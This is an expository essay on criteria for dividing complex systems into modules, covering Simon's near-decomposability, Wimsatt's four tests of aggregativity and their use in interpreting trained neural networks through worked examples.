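# Criteria for decomposing a complex system into modules, and their use on trained neural networks

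## Systems, parts and trained neural networks

Decomposing a complex system means dividing it into parts and stating what each part does, as a mechanic does with an engine or a physiologist with a body. The aim is to explain a *system property*, a feature of the whole such as the engine's power, from the contributions of the parts. The most useful parts to find are *modules*. A module is a group of parts that makes a distinct contribution and whose members interact more with each other than with the rest of the system. Philosophers of science have long disputed when a system has modules. Herbert Simon described systems whose interactions are strong within subsystems and weak between them, and William Wimsatt proposed four tests of whether a whole is the sum of its parts.

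Trained neural networks raise an unusual form of the same question, which is whether anyone can divide such a network into parts and understand them one at a time. A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. It multiplies by millions or billions of numbers called *weights*. Designers choose the shape of the network and a training procedure, but the procedure sets the weights, and no designer chose what each weight does. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers almost never understand the mechanisms behind the resulting abilities.

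Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how networks compute what they do, would like trained networks to be decomposable into modules, because they could then check a large system piece by piece. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) point out in *Clusterability in Neural Networks* that an analyst can inspect each module of a modular system separately and combine the findings into an account of the whole. Sharkey and colleagues hope to use such accounts to spot dangerous behaviour and to predict what a network will do in untested situations. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) write in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* that smaller pieces also make formal verification easier, provided that they preserve the behaviour of the original network.

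### A network with four hidden units

A network small enough to write out in full can illustrate the basic terms. This one receives two numbers, *a* and *b*, and should return *a* as output 1 and *b* as output 2. It has four *units*, also called neurons, between the inputs and the outputs. Each unit holds one number, its *activation*, which the network computes by multiplying each input by the weight on its connection to the unit, adding the results and replacing a negative total with zero. (Other networks use a different final step, such as the S-shaped tanh function.) Units at the same stage of the computation form a *layer*, and this layer is "hidden" because it is neither input nor output. The weights here are hand-picked to keep the arithmetic simple.

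| Unit | Activation (0 if negative) | Value when *a* = 3, *b* = 1 | Weight to output 1 | Weight to output 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a* + *b* | 4 | ½ | ½ |
| 2 | −*a* − *b* | 0 | −½ | −½ |
| 3 | *a* − *b* | 2 | ½ | −½ |
| 4 | *b* − *a* | 0 | −½ | ½ |

Output 1 is ½ × 4 + ½ × 2 = 3, and output 2 is ½ × 4 − ½ × 2 = 1, as the task requires. The same weights give the right answer for any *a* and *b*, positive or negative. The network has two layers of weights, eight into the hidden layer and eight out of it, so it is a two-layer network with sixteen weights.

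In larger networks, too, each layer is a function of the layer before it. Lee and colleagues write the activations of layer ℓ as h_ℓ = φ_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}), where h_0 is the input. Many networks also have *residual connections*, which add the input of a block of layers to the block's output. In the example, a residual connection around the hidden layer would add *a* and *b* to the two outputs, making them 2*a* and 2*b*. Deleting the entire hidden layer would then leave outputs of *a* and *b*, whereas in the original network it would leave two zeros.

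In practice, a training procedure finds the weights. It starts from random values and runs many examples through the network. The *training loss* is a number that measures how wrong the outputs are; here it could be the average of (output 1 − *a*)² + (output 2 − *b*)². The procedure repeatedly changes every weight slightly in whichever direction lowers the loss. This kind of loss depends only on the outputs. In another possible network, units 1 and 2 carry only *a*, one for its positive values and one for its negative values, while units 3 and 4 do the same for *b*. Eight of its sixteen weights are zero, and it splits into two halves with no connection between them. Both this network and the tangled one in the table have zero loss, so good performance is not evidence that a network has separate parts or that it lacks them.

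### Removing a part to see what changes

*Ablation* is the standard experiment for finding what a part does. The experimenter removes the part, or replaces its activity with a neutral value such as zero or its average over many inputs, and looks at how the outputs change.

When *a* = 3 and *b* = 1, setting unit 1 to zero in the network in the table changes the outputs from 3 and 1 to 1 and −1. Setting unit 3 to zero instead changes them to 2 and 2. Either deletion makes both outputs wrong. Deleting units 2 and 4 has no effect, but only because their activations are already zero on this input. When *a* = −3 and *b* = −1, units 1 and 3 are zero instead, and the outputs depend on units 2 and 4. An experimenter who tried enough inputs would find that every unit affects both outputs, and might well conclude that the network has no part for *a* and no part for *b*.

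### Units, weights or directions

That conclusion holds only for single units. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, look for modules among the weights because, they argue, the weights perform the computation and the units are only "wires" between them. Two jobs can share every unit and still use different weights, as they do in the example. Deleting the four weights that leave input *a* and the four that arrive at output 1 makes output 1 always zero, while output 2 still equals *b*. Deleting the other eight weights instead makes output 2 always zero, while output 1 still equals *a*.

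One can also divide the layer by *directions* in its activity. The four activations are the coordinates of a point in a four-dimensional space, with one axis for each unit, but the point can be measured along other directions too. Let *u* = ½(1, −1, 1, −1) and *v* = ½(1, −1, −1, 1). These directions are at right angles, and the point's distance is *a* along *u* and *b* along *v*. Ablating *u* means subtracting the part of the activity that lies along it. The activity (4, 0, 2, 0) then becomes (2.5, 1.5, 0.5, 1.5), and the outputs become 0 and 1. This removes *a* and leaves *b* intact, although all four activations change.

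A set of such directions is a *subspace*. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) searches for subspaces in real networks. Saha and colleagues multiply a layer's activity by a matrix Q and split the result into three blocks, one for each of two functions and one for everything else. They ablate a block by setting it to zero and mapping the activity back with the inverse of Q. The matrices they allow determine what can count as a part. If Q may only reorder the coordinates, the parts are groups of units. If Q may also rotate the space, the parts are subspaces at right angles to each other, as in the example. A more general invertible matrix also allows subspaces at other angles. Saha and colleagues report networks that fail the test for groups of units but pass it for subspaces. Allowing more matrices gives the search more chances to succeed,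 so it matters that they measured the effect of ablation on data not used in the search.

Parts of a network can also share individual weights. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) treat all the weights of a network as a single long vector, which has no obvious parts. They look for several vectors of the same length that add up to it, called *parameter components*. A single weight can then belong partly to one component and partly to another, and ablating a component means subtracting some or all of it from the weights. The method depends on their explicit assumption that a typical network does not use all of its mechanisms equally on every input. Without that, they think, a network could not be divided into separate functional units.

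The example can be divided by units if the jobs are changed. Units 1 and 2 together carry the sum *a* + *b*, and units 3 and 4 carry the difference *a* − *b*. Deleting units 3 and 4 makes both outputs the average of *a* and *b*, which preserves the sum but loses the difference. We therefore can't say whether the layer has two parts without specifying the kind of part and the two jobs, so a decomposition has to state what each part does.

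The obvious candidates for parts have mostly worked poorly in real networks. Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that single neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of feature, as do attention heads, the components of language models that move information between positions in a text. Whole layers seem too coarse. Directions in activity have worked better, but Sharkey and colleagues object that a network's mechanisms consist of weights and the nonlinear steps between them, and that activity is only what those mechanisms work on. The survey *Modularity in Deep Learning* (Sun and Guyon, 2023) suggests the single weight as the smallest part, since one can build modules by masking individual weights. It adds that an arbitrary set of weights need not form a valid module.

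### Three meanings of "module"

The meaning of "module" is as unsettled as the choice of parts, and Sun and Guyon found no agreed definition. Authors typically require one or two of these properties: autonomy, specialisation, reusability, replaceability and ease of combination. Researchers who study trained networks mostly use the word in one of three ways.

Some authors use "module" to mean a densely connected group. Filan and colleagues divide a network into sets of neurons with strong weights inside each set and weak weights between sets. Their definition depends only on the weights, not on the data or on what any set of neurons does. An earlier paper, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), uses "clusterable" and "modular" more or less interchangeably. By this standard, the hidden layer in the table has no modules, because all four units have identical connections apart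 from sign, so no way of pairing them is better than another.

Others use "module" to mean a group of parts that does one job. For Csordás and colleagues, a module is the set of weights responsible for a particular function, such as addition in a network that can both add and multiply. They ask whether a network uses different weights for different functions, and whether it uses the same weights each time it performs the same function. The example does well on the first question if the parts are weights.

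The remaining meaning comes from software engineering, where a module is a part that can be removed, replaced or reused on its own. Lee and colleagues want components that engineers can analyse, modify and reuse independently while the whole stays correct. Neither splitting a network along its architecture nor keeping its test score unchanged guarantees this. Two classifiers with the same score may disagree on inputs near a decision boundary, where a small change to the input flips the answer.

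A network can be modular in its wiring without being modular in its function, as experiments on small networks show. In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) built a network from two groups of 100 units, with every possible connection inside each group and only a fraction *p* of the possible connections between them. Each group received an image of one handwritten digit. The network had to return one digit or the other, depending on whether the two had the same parity, so each group could specialise in its own digit and pass on a single bit. Béna and Goodman measured the separation of the wiring as Q = ½ × (1 − *p*)/(1 + *p*), which runs from 0 for a fully connected network to ½ for two groups with no link. At Q = 0.35, where by this formula about 18 per cent of the possible cross-connections exist, they found little or no specialisation on any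 of their three measures. Two of the measures began to rise only above Q = 0.49, where fewer than about 1 per cent of the possible cross-connections exist. Q ignores the strength of connections, and the task is a toy one. Still, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) reports a similar result for groups of 25 units, with weak specialisation even at values of Q above 0.4.

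All three meanings appear in one study of image classifiers, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*. They divided a layer of 512 units into four groups and trained one network normally, one with a penalty that concentrated the weights inside the groups, and one in which each image passed through only the group with the strongest response. They then measured how much one can learn about an image's class from knowing which group was most active, on a scale that runs from 0 to about 1.39 for four groups. The network with clustered weights scored 0.049, barely above the normal network's 0.036, while the network with routing scored 0.649.

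The ablation results were less clear. Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each class to the group that its images activated most often, deleted the groups in turn, and compared the loss of accuracy on a group's own classes with the loss on all others. The gap was 21.9 percentage points with clustered weights, 11.0 with routing and 10.6 in the normal network. However, the clustered network had crowded its classes into fewer groups, and in the following layer routing had the largest gap. The first set of ablations alone would give a quite different ranking of the networks, so whether a group "does one job" depends on the measure.

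Specialisation did not make the groups usable alone either. Rossigneux and Haroun also trained a version with the same incentive to specialise but with all four groups active on every image. Its groups came to specialise in recognisable kinds of image. When they then switched off all but the most active group, the network was no longer reliable, because no group had been trained to produce a sufficient answer without the other three.

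## Wimsatt's four tests of whether a whole is the sum of its parts

In Rossigneux and Haroun's last network, what each group of units contributed depended on the presence of the others. Many properties of a system depend in this way on how its parts are put together, while others, such as weight, do not. Wimsatt designed his four tests to tell the two kinds apart. They began as handouts for courses he taught in Chicago in 1971 with the biologist Richard Levins, who had distinguished aggregate, composed and evolved systems. Wimsatt wrote the tests up in *Forms of Aggregativity* (1986). His later and longer *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems* (2006) calls a property of the whole *aggregative* if it passes all four.

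### Four conditions on a composition function

Suppose that a system S has parts s₁ to s_m, each with properties of its own such as a mass or a position. A *composition function* is an equation that gives a property P of the whole from the properties of the parts:

P(S) = F(properties of s₁, properties of s₂, …, properties of s_m)

For the mass of an engine, F adds the masses of its components. For the engine's power, F would be far more complicated and would have to include where each component sits and what it touches. Wimsatt regards the equation as an identity between levels, so both sides describe the same property, once for the whole and once in terms of its parts.

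P is aggregative, for a given division of S into parts, if it meets these conditions:

1. Intersubstitution: P stays the same when one rearranges the parts, or exchanges some of them for the same number of parts from a relevant class of equivalents. The algebraic counterpart is commutativity, as in *a* + *b* = *b* + *a*.
2. Size scaling: P remains the same kind of property when one adds or removes parts, and changes at most in amount. The counterpart is recursive generability, which means that a single rule gives the value for *n* parts from the value for *n* − 1 parts and the properties of the new one.
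3. Decomposition and reaggregation: P stays the same when one takes the system apart into subsystems and puts them together again. The counterpart is associativity, as in (*a* + *b*) + *c* = *a* + (*b* + *c*).
4. No cooperation or inhibition: the parts do not strengthen or weaken each other's effects on P. Wimsatt also calls this condition linearity.

Wimsatt presents the conditions as separately necessary and jointly sufficient, but he doubts that they are independent. He suspects close links between intersubstitution and reaggregation, and between size scaling and the absence of cooperation. He concedes in a note that if these links exist, the conditions are not all separately necessary. He thinks they are sufficient, though he would welcome additions.

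In algebra, commutativity and associativity are different properties. For example, averaging two numbers is commutative but not associative. Averaging 2 with 6 and the result with 10 gives 7, while averaging 6 with 10 and the result with 2 gives 5. The physical tests overlap more than these algebraic properties do, because regrouping the parts of a real object usually involves moving them.

### Amplifiers in series and in parallel

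Wimsatt illustrates the tests with electronic amplifiers. An ideal amplifier multiplies its input signal by a fixed number, called its gain. In a chain, where each amplifier passes its output to the next, the total gain is the product of the individual gains. Wimsatt's diagrams use letters for the gains. With gains of 2, 3, 5 and 4, for example, the total is 2 × 3 × 5 × 4 = 120, whatever the order. Removing the last amplifier reduces the total gain to 30, but the chain still amplifies. The chain can be extended to any length, and each new amplifier multiplies the total by its own gain. Grouping the four amplifiers into two pairs also gives 6 × 20 = 120.

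Wimsatt admits that the example seems to break the condition on cooperation, since the gains multiply rather than add. He passes it anyway because he thinks the exponent is what matters here, as perceived loudness follows it. In decibels, where a gain of *g* counts as 20 × log₁₀ *g*, the four amplifiers contribute 6.02, 9.54, 13.98 and 12.04, which add up to 41.58, the decibel value of 120. "The sum of its parts" therefore need not mean a literal sum. The verdict then depends on the choice of scale, a drawback Wimsatt accepts. He allows the question at hand and the purposes of the investigation to influence which operations count.

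Suppose that the signal, instead of passing through a single chain of amplifiers, splits into two branches of two amplifiers each and recombines by addition. With 2 and 3 in one branch and 5 and 4 in the other, the total gain is (2 × 3) + (5 × 4) = 26. Exchanging the 3 and the 5 changes it to (2 × 5) + (3 × 4) = 22. Swapping the two amplifiers within a branch, or swapping the two whole branches, leaves the original gain of 26 unchanged. The 24 possible arrangements of the four amplifiers produce only three gains: 26, 23 and 22.

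Wimsatt's own diagrams of mixed circuits show the same pattern. The amplifiers are interchangeable only within classes that depend on the circuit's layout, and whole clusters can often move as a unit. A failed test can thus be informative, because someone who could not see the wiring could use the swaps that leave the gain unchanged to work out which amplifiers share a branch.

Real amplifiers have a maximum output, so their order can matter even in a single chain. Suppose one amplifier has a gain of 2 and a ceiling of 10, and another has a gain of 10 and a ceiling of 100. If the gain-2 amplifier comes first, an input of 1 becomes 2 and then 20. If it comes second, the input becomes 10 and stays at 10, because the gain-2 amplifier has reached its ceiling. For positive inputs up to 0.5, both orders multiply the signal by 20, so an experimenter who used only weak signals would wrongly conclude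 that order never matters.

### Which properties pass

Wimsatt applied the tests to a range of properties, with the following verdicts among others. (A gamete is a sperm or egg cell.)

| Property of the whole | Intersubstitution | Size scaling | Reaggregation | No cooperation or inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Volume | For some divisions only | Yes | Yes | No |
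| Critical mass of fissionable material | Yes, with restrictions | No | Yes | No |
| Stability of a rock pile | No, unless the rocks are exactly alike | No | No | No |
| Frequency of gametes, with genes as the parts | No | No | No | Yes |
| Frequency of gametes, with chromosomes as the parts | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Gain of a chain of ideal amplifiers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gain of a chain of nonlinear amplifiers | No | Yes | Probably no | Yes |

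Mass is the only property in the table that Wimsatt considers truly aggregative, since the ideal amplifier does not exist. He adds the other quantities that physics conserves, such as momentum and net electric charge. These pass the tests however the system is divided, and he suggests that this is why they have conservation laws. Everyday reasoning relies on the same fact. Wimsatt (2006) remarks in *Reductionism and its heuristics* that if a butcher returns much less meat than the steer weighed, we suspect the butcher rather than an interaction that vanished when he cut the animal up.

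Unlike mass, volume fails when the parts affect how closely they pack. A litre of sand and a litre of pebbles make less than two litres together because the sand fills the gaps, and dissolving one substance in another can also reduce the total. Critical mass fails because adding enough uranium to a lump that cannot sustain a chain reaction produces one that can, which is a change in kind as well as quantity. The pieces also interact, because neutrons from one split atoms in another. Where critical mass does pass a test, it passes only if the shape and density stay the same. The rock pile does worst, because moving or removing one rock may bring down the rest, and only exchanging a rock for an identical one is safe.

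Wimsatt's clearest case of cooperation is haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Its four subunits together take up and release oxygen more efficiently than four separate ones would. Biologists can compare it with the lamprey's haemoglobin, which has a single unit. Detecting cooperation requires knowing what the parts do alone as well as together.

The table supports only half of Wimsatt's suspicion about independence. Intersubstitution and reaggregation usually give the same result, with chromosomes as the exception. Size scaling and the absence of cooperation differ more often. Volume passes the test of size scaling but fails the absence of cooperation, and the gamete frequencies do the reverse. The verdict on nonlinear amplifiers is also odd, given that Wimsatt calls the last condition linearity. Perhaps he means that no amplifier changes how another one responds, and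 that changing the order only changes the signal each receives.

### The verdict depends on the choice of parts

The two rows on gametes concern the same property and differ only in what counts as a part. A gamete carries one chromosome from each of the parent's pairs, and each chromosome carries many genes. Suppose one gene has versions *A* and *a*, another has versions *B* and *b*, and the two lie so close together on a chromosome that they almost never separate. In one population, half of the chromosomes carry *A* with *B* and the other half carry *a* with *b*. In another, all four combinations are equally common. Each version has a frequency of one half in both populations, so multiplying the frequencies predicts that a quarter of the gametes will carry *A* and *B*. That is right for the second population, but in the first, about half of the gametes carry both.

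Counting chromosomes instead of genes gives the right answer in both populations, so Wimsatt rates chromosomes as the more aggregative parts. They are still not fully aggregative. Suppose the two genes lie on different chromosomes, but the population starts with only two kinds of gamete, *AB* and *ab*. Multiplying chromosome frequencies predicts that a quarter of gametes will be *AB*. With random mating, the actual share falls from a half to 37.5 per cent in the next generation and 31.25 per cent in the one after that, approaching a quarter only gradually because each new organism receives its chromosomes in sets, one from each gamete.

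The outputs of the four-unit network from the previous section also pass the test of intersubstitution only if a part includes its connections. Swapping units 1 and 3 together with all their connections does not change the outputs, because each output is a sum and the order of its terms is irrelevant. If we swap the units but leave the outgoing connections where they are, each activation is multiplied by the other unit's outgoing weights, and for *a* = 3 and *b* = 1 the second output becomes −1 instead of 1. Amplifiers, too, pass only as whole units, because cutting one at random through a resistor does not yield two smaller amplifiers.

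Because the results depend on the choice of parts, an investigator can use the tests to compare decompositions and keep the one that passes the most tests or comes closest to passing. For measured quantities, Wimsatt suggests counting a property as unchanged if it stays within a tolerance of ±ε. For instance, rearranging the parts of the two-branch amplifier lowers its gain by at most about 15 per cent, from 26 to 22. The gain therefore passes the rearrangement test with a tolerance of 20 per cent but fails with a tolerance of 10 per cent.

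A more aggregative decomposition also gives a much simpler theory. Wimsatt adapts a table by the geneticist Richard Lewontin that gives the number of equations needed to predict how one gene evolves. If ten genes with two versions each vary in the population, the number is 524,799. It drops to 1,023 if gametes unite at random, to 10 if the versions of different genes also combine at random, and to 1 if the effects of the genes on fitness simply add up as well. Scientists have good reason to begin with the single equation. But Wimsatt warns that they may come to see the parts that make the theory simple as the system's natural parts for every purpose, when those parts may be "the right cuts for the wrong question".

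### How idealisation makes a property look aggregative

One might hope to settle the matter by inspecting the composition function, since a sum or a product is plainly commutative and associative. Wimsatt's counterexample comes from Levins, who wrote two equations for the fitness of an organism that meets several environments in turn. If *p*ᵢ is the proportion of environment *i* and *W*ᵢ is the organism's fitness when it lives only there, the equations are:

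- for fine-grained environments, W = Σ *p*ᵢ*W*ᵢ
- for coarse-grained environments, W = Π *W*ᵢ^*p*ᵢ

The sum applies when the environments alternate so quickly that the organism experiences their average. The product applies when each lasts long enough to be a separate obstacle that the organism must survive. The order of the environments affects fitness, although both equations look aggregative because neither includes it. Collecting all the short stretches of each environment into one long stretch turns a fine-grained sequence into a coarse-grained one, so the product applies instead of the sum. With fitnesses of 0.9 and 0.1 in equal proportions, the sum gives 0.5 and the product gives 0.3.

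The explanation is that Levins derived each equation as an approximation for a limited range of cases, within which only some reorderings are harmless. Which range applies depends on the organism. Wimsatt imagines a chequerboard of squares 10 metres wide, with air at 0°C over some and 50°C over the others. A water buffalo walking across it is bulky enough for the differences to even out, while a fruit fly might die before reaching the other side. None of this appears in the equations, so Wimsatt insists on checking the assumptions behind a composition function as well as its form.

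A system can also behave aggregatively because its organisation makes it do so. For example, the machinery that produces gametes is an elaborate adaptation, and it has the effect of making hereditary units behave almost as if they were independent. Wimsatt compares it to a computer that does sums, which is not itself a mere aggregate of its components. Someone searching for modules therefore cannot infer from a system's simple overall behaviour that its parts are simply arranged.

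Ignorance, like idealisation, tends to make a system look more aggregative than it is, because investigators who do not yet know how the parts interact tend to treat all the interactions as alike. Wimsatt thinks this explains the early overstatements about the Human Genome Project and the later retreat from them, as researchers added comparisons between species and studies of development. He calls the pattern predictable, but he was writing after the retreat had begun, so the case does not test his view.

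### Functional localisation fallacies

Wimsatt uses the term *functional localisation fallacy* for two mistakes. The first is to conclude, because one decomposition works well, that its parts are all that matters. The second, narrower mistake is to credit a property of the whole system to one important part alone.

The version most relevant to ablation is the assumption that a part's function is to do whatever the system fails to do without it. An engine sputters when a spark plug is missing, but the plug's function is to ignite the fuel, not to suppress sputtering. In the four-unit network, with inputs of 3 and 1, deleting unit 3 made the two outputs equal. We could describe the unit as preventing equal outputs, but it is much more informative to say that it carries the difference *a* − *b* when that difference is positive. Experimenters can make a similar mistake when they stimulate a part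 and take the resulting behaviour to be its function.

Wimsatt lists several ways such inferences go wrong. Removing a part may have one conspicuous effect and other, more important effects that the experiment is not set up to detect. A part may have more than one function, and researchers may stop looking once they have found the first. He thinks this delayed the discovery that haemoglobin also transports a form of nitric oxide, because everyone already knew that it carried oxygen. Several parts may share a function, and an experiment that removes only one of them will miss the contribution of the parts left in place. The intervention can also do damage of its own, as when biologists mark wild animals to count them and the marking affects their chances of survival.

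Wimsatt quotes a 1916 passage in which the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan warned that calling a trait the product of a particular gene means only that the trait is the gene's most conspicuous effect. Morgan was warning about an inference, and the experiments behind it are still useful. For example, it helps to know that an engine sputters without a spark plug, provided one then finds out what the plug does while the engine is running normally.

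### Emergence and reduction

Wimsatt uses the four tests to define *emergence*. A property of a whole is emergent if it fails at least one of them, and so depends on how the parts are organised. Wimsatt (1997), in *Aggregativity*, observes that most philosophical accounts of emergence are incompatible with *reduction*, the explanation of a whole through its parts. His own is compatible with it because he allows a reductive explanation to refer to the interactions among the parts as well as to their individual properties.

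Wimsatt's example is an electronic oscillator, made by connecting a coil, a capacitor and a resistor in a closed circuit with a voltage source. None of these components oscillates on its own, and connecting them in the wrong way produces no oscillator. We can calculate the frequency from the properties of the components using electrical theory. If the resistance is negligible, the frequency is 1/(2π√(LC)), where L is the inductance of the coil and C is the capacitance. The oscillation is therefore emergent even though electrical theory fully explains it.

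We can also decompose the oscillator, since its coil and capacitor do different jobs. Failing the tests is therefore no evidence against modules. If anything, modules require failure, because parts that make distinct contributions cannot freely change places. The parts of an aggregative system all contribute in the same way, and Wimsatt finds such systems relatively uninteresting because they have no division of labour. Someone looking for modules can use the pattern of failures, meaning which exchanges and regroupings of parts make a difference and by how much.

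One objection is that these tests make almost every property emergent, except mass and a few others, so the word hardly distinguishes anything. Wimsatt acknowledges that the criticism may be fair. He replies that his usage matches the intuitions of most scientists he knows, who want to keep both emergence and reduction, and that anyone who prefers a stronger concept will still need this one for the cases it covers. The reply is reasonable, but it supports using the four tests to classify kinds of dependence more than it supports calling the result "emergence".

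Kistler, in *The Material Mind*, defines emergence more strictly than Wimsatt, requiring an emergent property to give the whole causal powers that its parts lack. He needs this kind of requirement to exclude cases like a body weight of 70 kilograms, which belongs to a person and to no smaller part of that person but is hardly a new kind of property. Wimsatt's tests exclude it more directly, because mass is aggregative, but they count the stability of a rock pile as emergent along with the oxygen transport of haemoglobin. Kistler also holds that emergent properties can be reduced, so the compatibility of emergence and reduction does not depend on Wimsatt's weaker definition.

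Wimsatt also answers the worry, which he associates with the philosophers Carl Hempel and Ernest Nagel, that emergence describes our knowledge rather than the world. His own cases give the worry some support. In the classical model of heredity, the effects of genes pass every test except size scaling. In the later molecular model, a gene's effect can depend on its position, so the effects no longer pass the tests of intersubstitution and reaggregation, even though the genes themselves have not changed. Wimsatt replies that we can separate the influence of a theory from that of its object as long as we can vary both, and that comparing the verdicts of successive theories is a good way to do so. He expects later theories to find more emergence because they drop the simplifying assumptions of earlier ones, whereas the older positivist view predicted that emergence would disappear as science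 advanced.

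## Differential contributions and local relations

A property that fails one of Wimsatt's tests depends on how the parts are organised. A system can have such a property without having modules, because its parts may depend on each other so heavily that nobody can say what any one of them does. Levins's distinction between aggregate, composed and evolved systems, which prompted Wimsatt's analysis, already allows for this possibility.

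In passages from around 1970 that Wimsatt quotes, Levins defines an *aggregate system* as one whose properties are statistics of the properties of its parts, such as a mean or a variance. The parts all affect the whole in the same way, and they do not act on each other "in the model". For example, the inhabitants of a town influence each other in many ways, but someone calculating their average height can ignore those influences. Whether a system is an aggregate can therefore depend on the problem being studied.

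In a *composed system*, like an engineer's circuit, the arrangement of the components determines what the whole does. An engineer can still learn everything about each component by testing it alone, because components change only the signal passing through them, not how other components respond. The two-branch amplifier is a composed system because its gain of 26 follows from the wiring and four separately measured gains.

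In an *evolved system*, the subsystems have developed together, and it may be hard to decide what they are. *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences* (Schierwagen, 2018) quotes Levins's further remark that one can decompose such a system in many ways, and that the proper subsystems may be processes, physical subsets or something else. Wimsatt's approach is to use several partial descriptions of the same system, each with its own division into parts, and work out how the variables in one description affect those in another.

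Levins was not writing about trained neural networks, and his classification applies differently to their single units and to larger groups of units. A single unit meets the condition for a composed system, because its incoming weights determine its response to any input, whatever the other units do. Larger groups are more like the subsystems of an evolved system, because they develop together during training. Researchers have a complete record of the units and their connections, but it does not identify the stages of processing.

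Even designed objects can be hard to interpret in this way. The biologist John Maynard Smith told Wimsatt that he spent much of the Second World War as an aeronautical engineer, examining parts of crashed German aircraft. He had to work out which design differences were advantages and which were irrelevant.

### Strong links inside, weak links between

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) describes a condition under which one can study interacting subsystems separately. A system is *decomposable* if the interactions between its subsystems are negligible, like those between the molecules of a thin gas, and *nearly decomposable* if they are weak but not negligible.

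His example is a building with perfectly insulated outside walls. The walls between rooms are good but imperfect insulators, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose the cubicles start at very different temperatures. After several hours, each room has an almost uniform temperature, but the rooms may still differ. After several days, the whole building is at nearly the same temperature.

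For example, suppose a building has four cubicles, with cubicles 1 and 2 in one room and cubicles 3 and 4 in another. The coupling between two cubicles is the rate of heat flow per degree of temperature difference. It is 1 within each room and 0.01 between cubicles 2 and 3, the only pair linked through the wall.

| | Cubicle 1 | Cubicle 2 | Cubicle 3 | Cubicle 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubicle 1 | – | 1 | 0 | 0 |
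| Cubicle 2 | 1 | – | 0.01 | 0 |
| Cubicle 3 | 0 | 0.01 | – | 1 |
| Cubicle 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |

The large entries lie in two square blocks along the diagonal, and no entry outside the blocks exceeds a small number ε, here 0.01. Simon calls a table of this form a *nearly decomposable matrix*. If *T*₁ to *T*₄ are the temperatures, they change as follows:

- d*T*₁/d*t* = *T*₂ − *T*₁
- d*T*₂/d*t* = (*T*₁ − *T*₂) + 0.01(*T*₃ − *T*₂)
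- d*T*₃/d*t* = (*T*₄ − *T*₃) + 0.01(*T*₂ − *T*₃)
- d*T*₄/d*t* = *T*₃ − *T*₄

Inside a room, one cubicle cools while the other warms, so the difference between them shrinks at twice the rate of the coupling. If we ignore the weak link, the difference falls to about 37 per cent of its starting value in ½ = 0.5 time units. (The figure of 37 per cent is 1/*e*, the usual yardstick for exponential decay.)

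Heat flows between the rooms at 0.01 times the difference in temperature. Each room has two cubicles to warm or cool, so its average temperature changes at half that rate, and the two averages approach each other at 0.01 times their difference. This difference takes about 1/0.01 = 100 time units to fall to 37 per cent of its starting value, or 100.5 in the exact solution. The next table gives the temperatures from one set of starting values.

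| Time | Cubicle 1 | Cubicle 2 | Cubicle 3 | Cubicle 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| 3 | 29.8 | 29.7 | 10.3 | 10.2 |
| 100 | 23.7 | 23.7 | 16.3 | 16.3 |
| 500 | 20.1 | 20.1 | 19.9 | 19.9 |

Simon reports a proof that in every dynamic system with a nearly decomposable matrix, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only "in an aggregate way" in the long run.

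The four cubicles have both properties. Starting cubicles 3 and 4 ten degrees warmer changes the first room's temperature by less than 0.2 degrees at time 3, but by almost 5 degrees at time 500. Swapping the starting temperatures of cubicles 3 and 4, which keeps their average the same, changes the first room's temperature by only about 0.015 degrees at time 100. One thermometer per room is therefore enough to follow the whole building once each room has settled.

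When a system's parts form nearly independent groups, an investigator has far fewer interactions to consider. A system of 100 parts has 4,950 possible pairs. If the parts form ten such groups of ten, there are 450 pairs inside the groups and 45 pairs of groups. The total is 495, a tenth as many.

### How weak is weak enough?

Near-decomposability is a matter of degree. If the link between the rooms has a strength of 0.1, the difference between them takes about 10.5 time units to decay. At a strength of 1, it takes only about 1.7 units, not much longer than the differences inside the rooms, and the division into rooms is no longer very informative. Simon points out that the number of systems that qualify depends on how small we require ε to be.

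The choice of ε also affects which subsystems one finds. Covalent bonds have energies of roughly 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole and hydrogen bonds about 10, while the van der Waals forces between molecules are weaker still. Simon notes that a cut-off just below the strength of a covalent bond picks out individual molecules. With a cut-off just below the strength of a hydrogen bond, molecules hydrogen-bonded to each other would count as a single subsystem.

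Relations are *local* here when each part interacts mainly with a few others, which need not be close to it in space. Physical neighbours often interact strongly, but Simon observes that nerve cells and telephone wires allow strong and specific interactions over long distances. He would identify groups in a society by who talks to whom rather than by who lives near whom.

A system can have this structure and still contain a part that interacts with almost everything. Simon thinks a commodity's price depends mostly on a few other prices and quantities, along with some overall measures of the economy. But consumption is strongly linked to most other subsystems, so he has to modify the idea of near-decomposability to allow for it. Anyone dividing a system into modules may similarly have to set aside a part that serves all of them.

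Simon's two propositions do not carry over automatically to neural networks. They concern systems that change over time, whereas many networks compute an output in a single pass, with no slow approach to equilibrium. Later weights can also magnify a weak signal, so a connection with a weight of 0.01 has a large effect if the signal then passes through a weight of 1,000. Block structure in a network's weights therefore makes near-independence plausible, but one has to check that the blocks behave independently.

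### Why nearly decomposable systems might be common

Simon acknowledges that nearly decomposable systems are a very small share of all conceivable systems, but he argues that they are common in nature. He explains this mainly with a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches each have about 1,000 parts. If the telephone interrupts Tempus, his unfinished watch falls apart and he has to start again. Hora builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger one, and makes the watch from ten of the larger ones, so an interruption undoes only the subassembly in progress.

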